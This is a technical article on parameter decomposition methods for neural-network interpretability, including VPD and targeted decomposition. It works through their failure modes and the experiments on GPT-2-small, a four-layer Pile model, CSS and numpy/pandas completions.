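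Christensen and Riggs then suppressed these directions in the original model, and the probability of the right sport fell sharply. For Bryant, suppressing one direction on the first name and one on the last name worked best. They suggest this is because "Kobe" alone indicates basketball, while "Tiger" is usually not a name.

They also tested the suppression on text other than the two sentences. It had much smaller effects on 100 synthetic statements of fact, such as "The Mona Lisa was painted by Leonardo da Vinci". When they reversed the question and asked for the most famous athlete in golf, the edited model still output "Tiger Woods".

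### New computation in unused weights

Christensen and Riggs noticed that decomposing on very little data can also produce components that compute the output differently from the model. A decomposition needs only a small part of a large model to reproduce two sentences, and training can use the rest to build something new. For "Tiger Woods plays golf", a few rank-one pieces in the last layer could produce the right word directly, without any of the model's own steps. The decomposition would look compact but describe a different algorithm. They often saw a milder form of this, in which the last layer kept more subcomponents active than necessary so that the other layers could have very few.

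The remedy was two losses computed with only a random selection of layers replaced and the original weights kept in the rest. A shortcut in the last layer then often has to work with the original earlier layers, or is absent because the last layer keeps its original weights. More varied data also reduces the problem, because a component that always outputs "golf" would ruin the other predictions.

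This failure occurs on the chosen inputs, so a stricter test on the same inputs can catch it. In their later work on VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues object that nobody had tested SPD decompositions, including those of GPT-2, against the most damaging masks. The objection is fair, since Christensen and Riggs used only random masks and masks equal to the importances. But finding more damaging masks for the same two sentences would do little to constrain the free numbers in the two-by-two example, because that requires other inputs.

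### How far the criticism reaches

Vigouroux and Sharkey grant that a decomposition trained only on target data reproduces the target outputs, but argue that its components are "arbitrary in orthogonal directions", so ablating one has unpredictable effects on other inputs. An analyst also can't learn what a component does by looking for other texts that activate it, because its inner activations on those texts are arbitrary too. They apply this criticism to the GPT-2 decomposition, which they cite as the closest earlier work.

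The toy transformer mostly doesn't have this problem. It was decomposed on the same kind of random sequences it was trained on, and because its activation vector has only 16 numbers, those sequences very probably cover every direction the model uses.

This problem is much worse for the GPT-2 subcomponents. The two sentences have fewer than twenty tokens in total, so in the unmasked model the activations entering any one matrix span fewer than twenty dimensions. GPT-2-small's activation vectors have 768 entries, so the two sentences leave about 750 dimensions of each reading direction untested. Masking earlier layers adds some variety to the activations in later ones, but the athletes' subcomponents are in the first layer, with little before them to mask.

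Weight decay, which shrinks all the trained numbers a little at every step, may have reduced the arbitrary part. In the two-by-two example it favours $t=0$. At the published settings, and assuming the usual form of the optimiser, decay would shrink a number that nothing else affects by about 63% over the whole run. But these numbers are also affected by the requirement that the components sum to the original weights, which had a coefficient of one million. Also, $t=0$ need not be the right value, since a second group of inputs along $(1,1)^\top$ would make $t=-1$ the right one.

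The suppression results are sturdier than the subcomponents themselves, because Christensen and Riggs edited the original weights. The fall in the probability of "golf" is a fact about GPT-2-small, whatever one thinks of the decomposition that suggested the edit. They did not subtract the subcomponent, though. For a subcomponent with reading and writing directions $\hat v$ and $\hat u$, scaled to length 1, they changed the matrix to

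$$W-(\hat u^\top W\hat v)\,\hat u\hat v^\top,$$

which removes only as much of that direction as the original matrix contains.

In the two-by-two example, this edit subtracts $P_t/(1+t^2)$ instead of $P_t$. When $t=0$, the two edits are the same. When $t=5$, this edit shifts the output on $(0,1)^\top$ by only 0.38, while subtracting the whole component shifts it by 10. But this edit also barely changes the target, lowering the output on $(1,0)^\top$ from 2 to 1.92, so a large arbitrary part would tend to make the suppression fail. The suppression worked in GPT-2-small, which is some evidence that the three reading directions were mostly about the athletes' names, though in a large matrix the arbitrary part could also affect something important by chance.

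For the same reason, the small side effects that Christensen and Riggs found don't show that their subcomponents are safe to ablate. Vigouroux and Sharkey found heavy side effects when they subtracted whole subcomponents from a narrow decomposition of a different 12-layer model. The two results are compatible, since the edits, models and prompts all differed. The checks on GPT-2-small were also narrow, because the 100 statements are short factual sentences in English, much like the two that Christensen and Riggs decomposed, with no code, dialogue or longer prose.

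## Mechanisms that always occur together, and mechanisms that are rarely used

A decomposition can fuse two mechanisms into one component when the network uses both on every chosen input, always in the same proportion.

### One component or two

Take the two-by-two identity matrix $I$, and suppose that every input is $(1,1)^\top$. The matrix splits into a component and a remainder:

$$P=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta=I-P=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

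The component maps $(1,1)^\top$ to itself and the remainder maps it to zero, so one component is enough. If $(1,0)^\top$ and $(0,1)^\top$ also occur, the analyst can no longer ablate the remainder, because the component maps $(1,0)^\top$ to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)^\top$ and the remainder has to supply the missing $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)^\top$. The decomposition then needs two components.

The obvious pair has one component for each coordinate, but $P$ and $\Delta$ are also a valid pair, since both have rank one. The coordinate pair needs one component on $(1,0)^\top$ or $(0,1)^\top$ and two on $(1,1)^\top$, while $P$ and $\Delta$ need two on either of the first inputs and one on $(1,1)^\top$. If a fraction $q$ of the inputs is $(1,1)^\top$, the coordinate pair needs $1+q$ components on average and the other pair needs $2-q$, so the coordinate pair is better only when $q$ is below one half. A decomposition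 can't get by with one component on every input by adding $P$ to the coordinate components, along with $-P$ to keep the sum right. On $(1,1)^\top$, switching the coordinate components back on beside $P$, with $-P$ off, would double the output, which violates the requirement that unneeded components be removable in any combination.

A single rank-one piece can replace two subcomponents of one matrix if the ratio of their inner activations, $a_1=V_1^\top x$ and $a_2=V_2^\top x$, is the same on every input. Their combined output, $a_1U_1+a_2U_2$, is then always a multiple of one fixed vector. If the ratio varies, as it does between $(1,1)^\top$ and $(1,2)^\top$, the decomposition still needs two pieces.

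### 77 subcomponents against 1,708

Vigouroux and Sharkey report what looks like large-scale merging in the four-layer language model that VPD had already decomposed. Their targeted decomposition of two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", has 77 live subcomponents, while the same prompts activate 1,708 in the full-data decomposition. They attribute the difference to merging, since subcomponents from distinct mechanisms can always be active together, with constant inner activations, on two such narrow prompts.

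A large drop was to be expected. The two prompts have three tokens each, and both begin with "import". The model processes tokens from left to right, so its activations at that first token are the same in both prompts, and each matrix receives at most five different activation vectors. If these are linearly independent, five rank-one pieces can reproduce the matrix's outputs exactly, with each piece responding to only one of the vectors. That makes 120 pieces for 24 matrices. The full-data decomposition uses an average of 71 pieces per matrix on these prompts, far more than can be distinguished using five activation vectors.

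The counts don't show that all the missing subcomponents were merged rather than left out, and several other factors may have widened the gap. For example, 1,708 may be too high. An average position activates 205 subcomponents of the full-data decomposition, so six average positions would activate at most 1,230 different ones, but these prompts activate at least 285 per position. The predictor of causal importance was trained on texts of 512 tokens, and it may have overestimated importance if it received the bare prompts, which are much shorter. Many of the subcomponents it identifies as important also matter little. The model's prediction loss was 2.94 when Bushnaq and colleagues kept every subcomponent with an importance above zero, and 2.95 when they kept only those above 0.1.

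The training settings also differed. The two-prompt run lacked the frequency penalty that encourages splitting in VPD. Its importance penalty ended at 0.001, five times VPD's, though with a different exponent. It searched for the most damaging masks only in the last fifth of training, so the masks tested the subcomponents less severely for most of the run. The run filled only 77 of its 1,920 subcomponent slots, so lack of room was not the problem.

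Redundancy might account for some of the rest. If two mechanisms do the same job, a decomposition can reproduce the output with one of them and leave the other in the remainder. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested for this by ablating each subcomponent twice, once in the full model and once in a reduced model containing only the active subcomponents. If a hidden duplicate exists, the ablation should do much less damage in the full model. They first tried the test on a toy model that they had forced to learn a copying task twice, in two attention layers, and found many duplicates. They found no clear sign of duplicates when they applied the test to a decomposition of a 12-layer model on the same two prompts. This is mildly reassuring about the 77, although those come from a different model and the test works only for the small fraction of subcomponents whose removal barely affects the full model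 but clearly affects the reduced one.

Merging on these prompts is therefore almost unavoidable, but nobody knows how much of the gap it explains. One could test this by comparing the outputs of the 77 subcomponents on the two prompts with those of the 1,708, matrix by matrix. Equal outputs would suggest merging, while smaller outputs from the 77 would suggest omission. The 77 are at least not random, since 69 of them closely match subcomponents from decompositions of a single prompt. Vigouroux and Sharkey conclude that the analyst must choose target data that separate the components of interest at the desired level of detail. That requires some idea in advance of what those components are.

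### Circuits in constant use

Broad data don't separate everything either. In the discussion under the May 2026 forum post on VPD, Bushnaq expected trouble with circuits that are always in use, or always in use together. The first case is an instance of the second, since circuits that are always in use are always in use together. If two circuits are sometimes used separately, Bushnaq argued, separating them should lower the training loss, and the remaining difficulty is optimisation.

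VPD did isolate some subcomponents that are almost always in use. In the second of the model's four layers, one subcomponent of the query matrix and one of the key matrix together direct attention to recent words. They are causally important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. Most other subcomponents in that layer are important on only a fraction of tokens, and VPD can use this difference to separate them from these two. The two also belong to different matrices, so a single rank-one subcomponent could not have combined them. The example therefore doesn't show whether VPD could separate two mechanisms within one matrix when both are almost always in use.

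VPD may work less well in larger models. Cao and colleagues applied it to a single matrix in each of three models and measured the overlap between pairs of components, defined as the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is. The average overlap was 0.01 in GPT-2-small, but 0.44 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.18 in Qwen-3-8B. With their own method, which ties each component to a feature of the activations, it was 0.03 or less in all three. A language model judge also scored exactly at chance when identifying which texts belonged to a given VPD component in Gemma.

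Both methods trained on the same amount of text, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. Cao and colleagues attribute it to VPD's reliance on the model's final output, and propose an extra loss at the output of the matrix. With that loss, the overlap fell to 0.14 in Gemma but rose to 0.24 in Qwen. Cao and colleagues were testing VPD against their own method, and VPD needs careful tuning for each model, so these results are weak evidence of what VPD could achieve. They do suggest that heavy co-occurrence isn't limited to tiny prompt sets.

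### Grouping subcomponents by co-activation

A mechanism that spans several matrices needs several subcomponents, which then have to be grouped into one component. Bushnaq and colleagues do this after training, grouping subcomponents that are active at the same positions. Grouping requires its own set of inputs, so the data affect the components both during training and during grouping.

The procedure treats grouping as a problem of finding the shortest description. It first rounds each causal importance to 0 or 1, with a cutoff of 0.01. A group counts as active at a position if any of its members is. If there are $k$ groups, group $i$ is active at $s_i$ positions and contains $r_i$ rank-one pieces, the cost is

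$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\big(\log_2k+\alpha\,r_i\big).$$

The term $\log_2k$ is the number of bits needed to name one group out of $k$, and $\alpha r_i$ is the length of the description of the group's contents. Merging two groups leaves one fewer name to record whenever both are active, but when only one is active, the description must also include the other's contents. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how much the contents count relative to the names. The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges pairs, usually choosing one of the merges that give the shortest total description. It continues until only one group remains, then goes back to the point at which merging stopped shortening the description.

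For two single subcomponents that are active equally often, let $\rho$ be the share of one's active positions at which the other is active too. When $k$ is large, merging them lowers the cost if

$$\alpha<\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\log_2k}{2}.$$

With 10,000 groups and $\alpha=1$, two subcomponents merge when $\rho$ exceeds about 0.13. Suppose that on a broad collection of text, each is active at 1,000 positions, and 100 of these are shared. Then $\rho$ is 0.10 and they stay separate. If the analyst keeps only the computer code, where each is active at 400 positions, including all 100 shared ones, $\rho$ rises to 0.25 and they merge, although neither subcomponent has changed. With $\alpha=10$, the threshold would be about 0.60, and they would stay separate on both collections.

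Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune $\alpha$ carefully and seldom used the groups, because they could usually interpret the subcomponents individually. They also note that the method compares activity only within the same position. An induction head, which continues repeated patterns, may use its query and key subcomponents at different positions, so the clustering could miss the connection.

In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner tested how well co-activation identifies mechanisms, using 20 published decompositions of toy networks with known mechanisms. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, grouping by the unrounded importances scored 0.99. Rounding them with a cutoff of 0.1 lowered the score to 0.98, and VPD's default cutoff of 0.01 lowered it to 0.76. Mayner also planted the correct groups in another 27 decompositions, where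 co-activation carried no information about the groups and scored at chance. Fisher cosine, a rival measure based on output gradients, scored 0.36 there, although it had failed on the published networks.

Mayner also compared ways of grouping VPD's subcomponents in the language model, where the correct grouping is unknown. Groups based on co-activation preserved the model's predictions better than two gradient-based alternatives. On the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", the selected co-activation groups alone restored nearly all of the model's preference for "her", while the alternatives restored almost none. This is good evidence for grouping by co-activation on ordinary text. But Mayner built and tested the groups on text from the same source, so the comparison can't show whether they would hold up if the data changed.

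### A penalty on frequent use

Mechanisms that never occur together can also merge into one subcomponent if their sum has rank one.

Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with a theoretical network, described in the forum post *Ping pong computation in superposition*, that packs many small circuits into the same neurons. The neurons of each layer form blocks, and only one circuit runs on any given input. Its computation alternates between two blocks, while a large negative bias turns off the rest. Circuits can share a block because they never run at the same time. In their version, 64 rank-one circuits fit into layers of 21 neurons, and groups of eight share the same source or target neurons. The eight matrices in a group add up to another rank-one matrix, so eight subcomponents can take the place of 64 circuits.

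The penalty on importance does not favor the 64, because only one circuit runs on each input, so exactly one subcomponent is important under either description. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of the same fault in real decompositions. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the inner activation was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

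VPD's frequency-minimality loss is meant to break such pieces up. For each subcomponent it adds the importances over all positions in the batch and multiplies the total by a slowly growing function of itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}}=\frac{1}{BT}\sum_{c}s_c\log_2(1+s_c),\qquad s_c=\sum_{b,t}g_{b,t,c}^{\,p}.$$

Doubling how often a subcomponent is important more than doubles its penalty. Suppose a batch has 1,000 positions, and the network uses one mechanism on 300 of them and another on a separate 100, with importances of 1 in each case. The penalties are

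$$\text{merged: }\ 0.4\log_2 401\approx3.46,\qquad \text{split: }\ 0.3\log_2 301+0.1\log_2 101\approx3.14.$$

Importance minimality gives 0.4 either way, so the lower frequency penalty favours splitting. In the ping pong network, if each of the 64 circuits ran on 100 positions, the frequency penalty would be 9.65 with eight subcomponents and 6.66 with 64.

The tie-break depends on the two mechanisms rarely occurring together. Suppose that both write to the same direction, so that one merged piece gives the right output even when both are active. With VPD's relative weights for its two penalties, merging again gives the lower total penalty once the mechanisms share 27 of the 1,000 positions. If the network used them independently, they would share 30 on average, so chance overlap alone is enough to favour the merged piece at these frequencies. For mechanisms a hundred times rarer, chance overlap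 almost vanishes and splitting gives the lower total.

Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm with an argument about precision. A computer stores each subcomponent with a small rounding error, which does a little harm each time the subcomponent is used. Subcomponents that are used more often therefore need more bits to keep the total harm below a fixed limit, and the number of extra bits grows with the logarithm of the number of uses. They say they arrived at the formula largely by trial and error and aren't confident that it is the best choice. In their experience, giving this term too little weight leaves fewer subcomponents, each mixing several functions.

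The frequency penalty could also split a single mechanism. Suppose one subcomponent copies both common and rare words, and the activations for the two kinds of word lie in separate subspaces. Its reading direction can then be written as a sum $V=V_A+V_B$, where $V_A$ gives zero on the rare words and $V_B$ gives zero on the common ones. Replacing the subcomponent with two, one reading from $V_A$ and the other from $V_B$, lowers the penalty without changing any output, though the copying might reasonably count as one mechanism.

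Work on another kind of method suggests that this worry is realistic. Dutta and Gurevych (2026) searched the existing parts of five language models for circuits that copy a sequence, varying how common the tokens were. The circuits differed in structure between frequency bands, but these differences didn't correspond to differences in function, a pattern they call phantom specialization. Components can also be more general than researchers hope. In GPT-2-small, Cao and colleagues found a component for "token following a name" where they had hoped for something as specific as "token after John".

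### Why rarity cancels out

It might seem that a method which averages over inputs must neglect mechanisms the network rarely uses. In a simplified version of the objective, it doesn't. Let the loss be the average reconstruction error plus a fixed cost $c$ for each important component on each input. Consider one component that the network uses on a fraction $f$ of inputs. Counting it as important on those inputs lowers the error by $b$ each time, and elsewhere it makes no difference. The average loss then changes by

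$$fc-fb=f(c-b).$$

The component lowers the total loss whenever each use removes more loss than it adds. The size of $f$ doesn't matter as long as it is above zero, because both amounts shrink together when the component is used less often.

VPD's actual cost per use isn't fixed, because of the frequency penalty, but the difference works in favour of rare mechanisms. With the published weights, a component with importance 1 on $s$ positions in the batch costs on average

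$$0.0002+0.0001\log_2(1+s)$$

per use. A batch has 64 texts of 512 tokens, or 32,768 positions. A component important at every position costs about 0.0017 per use, one important at 1% of positions about 0.0010, and one important at a single position 0.0003. If the error is a KL divergence averaged over positions, a rare mechanism therefore needs to improve the output less, each time it occurs, than a common one does.

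The cancellation applies to adding one component while everything else stays fixed. It doesn't apply to a choice between two ways of dividing the same weights when each uses fewer components than the other on some inputs. In the identity-matrix example, the better pair of components depended on whether $(1,1)^\top$ made up more than half of the data.

### How rare mechanisms still get lost

The argument about $f$ describes the best possible solution, but training may not reach it. VPD trained on about 13 billion positions. A mechanism used once in a million positions would have come up about 13,000 times, and one used once in a billion about 13 times. A mechanism used once in ten billion positions would have had a 27% chance of never coming up. Even the one-in-a-million mechanism would appear in only about 3% of batches. In the other 97%, training adjusts the same vectors to suit other mechanisms.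 The predictor of causal importance also has to learn when the mechanism matters from these few examples.

The frequency penalty also does less to keep rare mechanisms separate than common ones. Merging two equally common mechanisms that never coincide doubles the count inside the logarithm, which adds about 1 per use. But VPD computes the counts one batch at a time, and two one-in-a-million mechanisms seldom occur in the same batch, so merging them adds only about 0.02 per use on average. Rare mechanisms whose sum has rank one may therefore stay merged, even if each occurs thousands of times during training.

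When the decomposition misses a mechanism, that mechanism's weights end up divided among subcomponents shaped by other inputs. Making more subcomponents available is unlikely to help. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available eightfold, the number in use barely changed.

A rare mechanism can also be recovered correctly and then overlooked. Bushnaq and colleagues count a subcomponent as alive if its average importance is above one in a million. A subcomponent with importance 1 at one position in two million and 0 elsewhere falls below this cutoff, even if it captures its mechanism perfectly.

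When no text in the data uses a mechanism, $f$ is zero, so the change in the loss, $f(c-b)$, is zero however large $b$ is, and training longer on the same data won't find the mechanism. An analyst who suspects a mechanism is missing can add texts that use it or, if the data already contains a few, repeat those. Repetition raises $f$ but adds no new activations, so it can't separate mechanisms that always occur together in those texts.

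## Decomposing on pretraining data and on a narrow target set

An analyst who doesn't yet know which mechanisms a network contains can't choose texts that separate them, so the usual starting point is the network's own training data. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* (2025), an introduction to SPD, explains this choice with a bicycle. You could find its braking mechanism by removing parts one at a time and checking whether the bicycle still brakes. This requires knowing which task to test, and nobody has a list of the tasks a large language model performs. The training data replace that list because they contain the situations the network learned to handle. Parts that matter in exactly the same situations then count as one mechanism.

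### A whole model decomposed on the Pile

Bushnaq and colleagues could run VPD on the model's pretraining data because they had trained the model themselves. It has 67 million parameters, but they did not decompose the 39 million that convert between words and vectors. The model learned from about 52 billion tokens of the Pile, a large collection of web pages, scientific papers, computer code and other text, without the copyrighted parts. They used 13 billion tokens from the same collection for the decomposition.

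Each of the four layers had room for 9,728 subcomponents:

| Layer | Available | Live | Used per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 4 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| All | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

About a quarter of the available subcomponents ended up live, and an average position in a text needs about 2% of those. Bushnaq and colleagues tested how much of the model this small selection explains by measuring how well the model predicts the next token when parts of its weights are missing. Every row below except the first also leaves out the remainder.

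| Weights kept | Prediction loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded subcomponents cut by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

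A loss of 2.71 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 6.7% (a geometric mean), compared with 4.9% at a loss of 3.02. The last column compares each reduced model with earlier stages of the original model's training. With only the subcomponents whose importance is above zero, the model predicts about as well as the original did after 11.8% of its training. Late training improves the loss very slowly, so even a small increase in loss looks large on this measure. Leaving out the remainder adds only 0.01 to the loss, but the resulting model is equivalent to the original trained with almost a fifth less compute.

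The worst cases are also far worse than the averages. Random cuts to the unneeded subcomponents produce a KL divergence of about 0.24 from the original model's predictions. A search for the most damaging cuts raises it to 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, since a strong enough search can exploit harmless noise, but they think a decomposition could do much better. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents ruins the model's predictions, even on the kind of text the decomposition was meant to explain.

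They also trained a two-layer model on SimpleStories and decomposed it on the same stories. The components and the diagrams of how they influence one another were cleaner. But the model was smaller and had less to learn, so this result can't show whether narrower data would also give cleaner components for a model trained on the whole Pile.

### Editing the model with its components

If the components capture something real, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with emoticons. They found six subcomponents in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but respond little to the same character elsewhere. They replaced the writing direction of one subcomponent with a direction that favours the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

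Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds a small trained matrix to an existing one. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the text around the emoticons less than the edit did, but disturbed text in general more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less than the edit did. The researchers chose emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with them, so they call the example cherry-picked.

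In August 2026, a researcher used the same decomposition to make the model worse at German. The researcher first trained only the scale factors of sixteen subcomponents linked to German. This raised the model's loss on German to about 10.83, the loss from giving every token the same probability, but it often made the model much worse at French, Spanish and Italian too. The subcomponents may not have been specific to German, since most of their labels, which a language model had written, mentioned foreign languages in general.

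The researcher then kept only the subcomponent whose label mentioned German and no other language, which left a single number to train. The better solutions made this number negative, so that the subcomponent wrote the opposite of what it normally writes. Training on about four tokens of German text reduced the model's performance on German to chance while adding less than 0.1 to the loss on English. LoRA needed 32 tokens to do the same. The training penalised changes to English but not to any other language, yet the single-number edit barely affected French and Spanish. LoRA damaged both, even when the researcher confined it to the matrix that contains the German subcomponent.

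Italian suffered under the single-number edit as well. On closer inspection, the subcomponent seemed to respond to Italian too, so its label was wrong.

VPD found a component that affects German and largely spares French and Spanish, although nobody had set German as a target. It could do this because the Pile contains enough text in all three languages. But broad data don't guarantee that components will match human categories, and this one also affects Italian. German and Italian seldom appear at the same position in a text, so two mechanisms may share one rank-one component because the network rarely needs both at once. A single mechanism could also serve both languages for some other reason. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

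The edit also does not show that this subcomponent contains the model's knowledge of German. Reversing a subcomponent actively pushes predictions in a wrong direction, which could damage the model's German predictions even if most of the relevant computation happens elsewhere. The researcher acknowledged that the method used more German data than the four tokens, because the decomposition had already used all the German in its 13 billion tokens. The test sentences came from the proceedings of the European Parliament, which the Pile also contains, so the edit was tested on a familiar kind of text.

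### Larger models and substitute data

The evidence from larger models is so far less encouraging than the May 2026 announcement of VPD, in which Bushnaq and colleagues considered parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Cao and colleagues tested edits on single matrices of GPT-2-small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They chose a feature of the matrix's output, deleted the components with the largest estimated effect on it, and measured how much of the resulting change fell on that feature. They then divided this share by the share after deleting the same number of random components. For VPD, the ratio was 0.9 in GPT-2-small, 0.5 in Gemma and 0.9 in Qwen, so choosing components was no better than deleting them at random. For their own method, the ratio was between 2.7 and 6.7.

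The test somewhat favours Cao and colleagues' method, because the features came from a sparse autoencoder and the method builds its components around such features. VPD also had only one matrix to work on in each model. Even so, the emoticon and German edits are two selected successes in one small model, while Cao and colleagues averaged their results across 50 features in each of three models.

These decompositions also used substitutes for the training data. OpenAI never released the text it trained GPT-2 on, so Cao and colleagues used OpenWebText, a public imitation of it. They used the Pile for Gemma and Qwen, whose developers haven't published their training data either. A full-data decomposition of such a model depends on the analyst's guess about what the full data were. Cao and colleagues did not vary the data, so it is unclear how much the substitutes contributed to VPD's poor results.

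### Two streams of data

Full-data decomposition also takes a lot of compute, much of it used on mechanisms the analyst may not care about. Bushnaq and colleagues suggested applying VPD to a subset of the data, which would find fewer subcomponents but might take much less compute. The simplest version, decomposing on the subset alone, leaves the components arbitrary in every direction the subset doesn't test.

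The targeted method of Vigouroux and Sharkey adds a second set of inputs to deal with this. The target stream contains what the analyst wants to explain, which can be anything from one prompt to a whole programming language. The non-target stream is a sample of the model's original training data. At each step, the method runs one batch from each stream and uses both to adjust the subcomponents and the predictor of their importance.

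In both streams, the method replaces each weight matrix $W$ with

$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,U_cV_c^\top+m_\Delta\,\Delta,\qquad \Delta=W-\sum_c U_cV_c^\top.$$

The masks $m_c$ and $m_\Delta$ determine how much of each subcomponent and of the remainder stays in place. As in VPD, $m_c$ can't fall below the predicted importance $g_c$. The two streams differ in how the method sets the masks:

| | Target batch | Non-target batch |
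|---|---|---|
| Subcomponent masks | Between $g_c$ and 1, set to do the most damage | Between $g_c$ and 1, set at random |
| Remainder mask | Between 0 and 1, set to do the most damage | Always 1 |
| Penalty on importance | Yes | Yes, at twice the weight |

Random masks on the target batches help early in training, before the search for damaging masks begins. There is no penalty on the size of the remainder, so the subcomponents only need to account for the target set and don't have to add up to the original weights.

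The remainder has to be removable on target batches, because otherwise the method could set every subcomponent to zero and leave the remainder equal to $W$. The outputs would then be perfect and the importances would incur no penalty, but the decomposition wouldn't explain anything.

Testing only with the remainder fully switched off would leave another loophole. The subcomponents could produce the right output through a computation the model doesn't use, while the remainder absorbed the difference between their weights and the model's. The method searches over partial removals, so it also tests mixtures of the two sets of weights, such as a network in which one matrix is nearly intact and another has lost its remainder. A computation the model doesn't use is less likely to work in all of these mixtures.

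On non-target batches the remainder stays on, which spares the subcomponents from having to explain the rest of the Pile. If the method removed the remainder there as well, the task would again be a full-data decomposition. With $m_\Delta=1$, the masked matrix simplifies to

$$W'=W-\sum_c(1-m_c)\,U_cV_c^\top.$$

This is the original matrix with some amount of each subcomponent subtracted. An analyst ablates a subcomponent by the same kind of subtraction, so the non-target batches directly test whether such an edit would disturb the model's output on ordinary text.

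That check would be useless without the penalty on importance. The predictor could give every subcomponent an importance of 1 on non-target text, which would force all the masks to 1 and leave the weights unchanged. The output would then be correct however badly the subcomponents interfered with non-target text. The penalty applies to both streams, so the loss is lower when the subcomponents are shaped so that they aren't needed on non-target text. Mechanisms that the model uses only on non-target text end up in the remainder, which incurs no penalty. Mechanisms that it uses on both kinds of text can stay among the subcomponents, and the predictor can mark them as important wherever they are needed. The penalty has twice the weight on non-target batches because fewer subcomponents are active there.

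### Three features out of a hundred

Vigouroux and Sharkey first tried the method on the toy network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Decomposition on the full data splits the network's input matrix into 100 mechanisms, one per feature. When they chose features 5, 10 and 15 as the target, the method found exactly three subcomponents in that matrix, one per target feature. The predictor also learned to leave these subcomponents inactive when other features were present.

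The targeted run needed about 500 training steps, compared with about 2,500 for the full decomposition. It also worked with as few as five subcomponent slots per matrix, whereas the full decomposition needs at least 100. This is a good test of whether the method can ignore mechanisms outside the target set, since the right answer is known. But the features in this network are separate by design, unlike those in most text, so choosing three of them also chooses three mechanisms.

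### Everything the model uses for CSS

Vigouroux and Sharkey used CSS, the language that describes the layout and colours of web pages, as a more realistic target. They took the CSS files in the Pile and deleted the comments so that the decomposition wouldn't also pick up mechanisms for ordinary English. They used the same four-layer model as VPD, with general text from the Pile as the second stream.

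This run needed two additions to keep dead subcomponents from interfering. One was a test with every subcomponent fully on and the remainder off. The other gradually shrank the weights of subcomponents that were never important.

The run produced 1,638 live subcomponents, with an average of 89.6 in use at each position. It took about 7% of the compute of the full-data decomposition, with an eighth as many training steps and a much smaller predictor (two layers instead of eight). Vigouroux and Sharkey don't report whether a full-data run would also work with such a small predictor, so the narrower target may not account for the whole reduction in compute.

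The decomposition on CSS is reported to match or exceed the accuracy of the full-data decomposition. Under damaging masks, the CSS run had a KL divergence of 0.45, compared with 0.83 or more in the published tests of the full-data decomposition. But those tests used general text, and CSS is highly repetitive, so a fairer comparison would run both decompositions on the same CSS files.

Vigouroux and Sharkey next built a model out of the 1,638 subcomponents alone. A year earlier, *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* had suggested building such a specialist, which keeps the parts needed for one task and can do nothing else. The specialist's predictions diverged from the original model's by about 0.6 on CSS from another collection of code, and by 2 or more on every other language they tried, including English. The specialist often defaulted to a single word, "the" in English and "count"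 in Python.

So the subcomponents contain much of what the model uses for CSS but too little of what it uses for anything else. However, 0.6 is still a substantial difference. It is more than twice the 0.24 that random masks produced in the full-data decomposition, although the two were measured on different text.

Removing CSS from the model is harder than extracting it. Many of the 1,638 subcomponents are also used on other kinds of text, so subtracting them all would do widespread damage. Vigouroux and Sharkey instead looked for subcomponents that are often active on CSS and rarely on the Pile in general, then inspected the candidates by hand. One helps predict a hyphen after a keyword, and another helps predict units such as "px" after a number. A third is active on the spaces that indent CSS but not on those that indent Python.

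Ablating any one of these three subcomponents made the model worse at CSS and didn't affect its performance on the other languages. Some were also active in web pages and Python files, but only where those files contained snippets of CSS. The indentation subcomponent is the most striking, because the spaces look the same in both languages. Vigouroux and Sharkey suspect that it also carries some information about being inside CSS, but they haven't worked out how.

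### Erasing and swapping two completions

For a larger test, Vigouroux and Sharkey used a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, excluding word embeddings. They again targeted the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with the standard abbreviations "np" and "pd". The method found 248 subcomponents.

They subtracted these from the model one at a time and measured the damage on each prompt. Some mattered only for "np", some only for "pd" and some for both. Every subcomponent mattered for at least one prompt, since the method leaves weights that matter for neither in the remainder. They also measured the damage on more than 100,000 tokens of general text from the Pile, excluding passages that contained either prompt. For each subcomponent they recorded the 99th percentile of the damage, to catch rare but severe side effects. Some of the shared subcomponents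 mattered in ordinary text, including some active at the start of every line. Those specific to one prompt had almost no effect outside it.

Removing the prompt-specific subcomponents erased both completions. On other text, the edited model's predictions stayed within a divergence of 0.01 of the original's.

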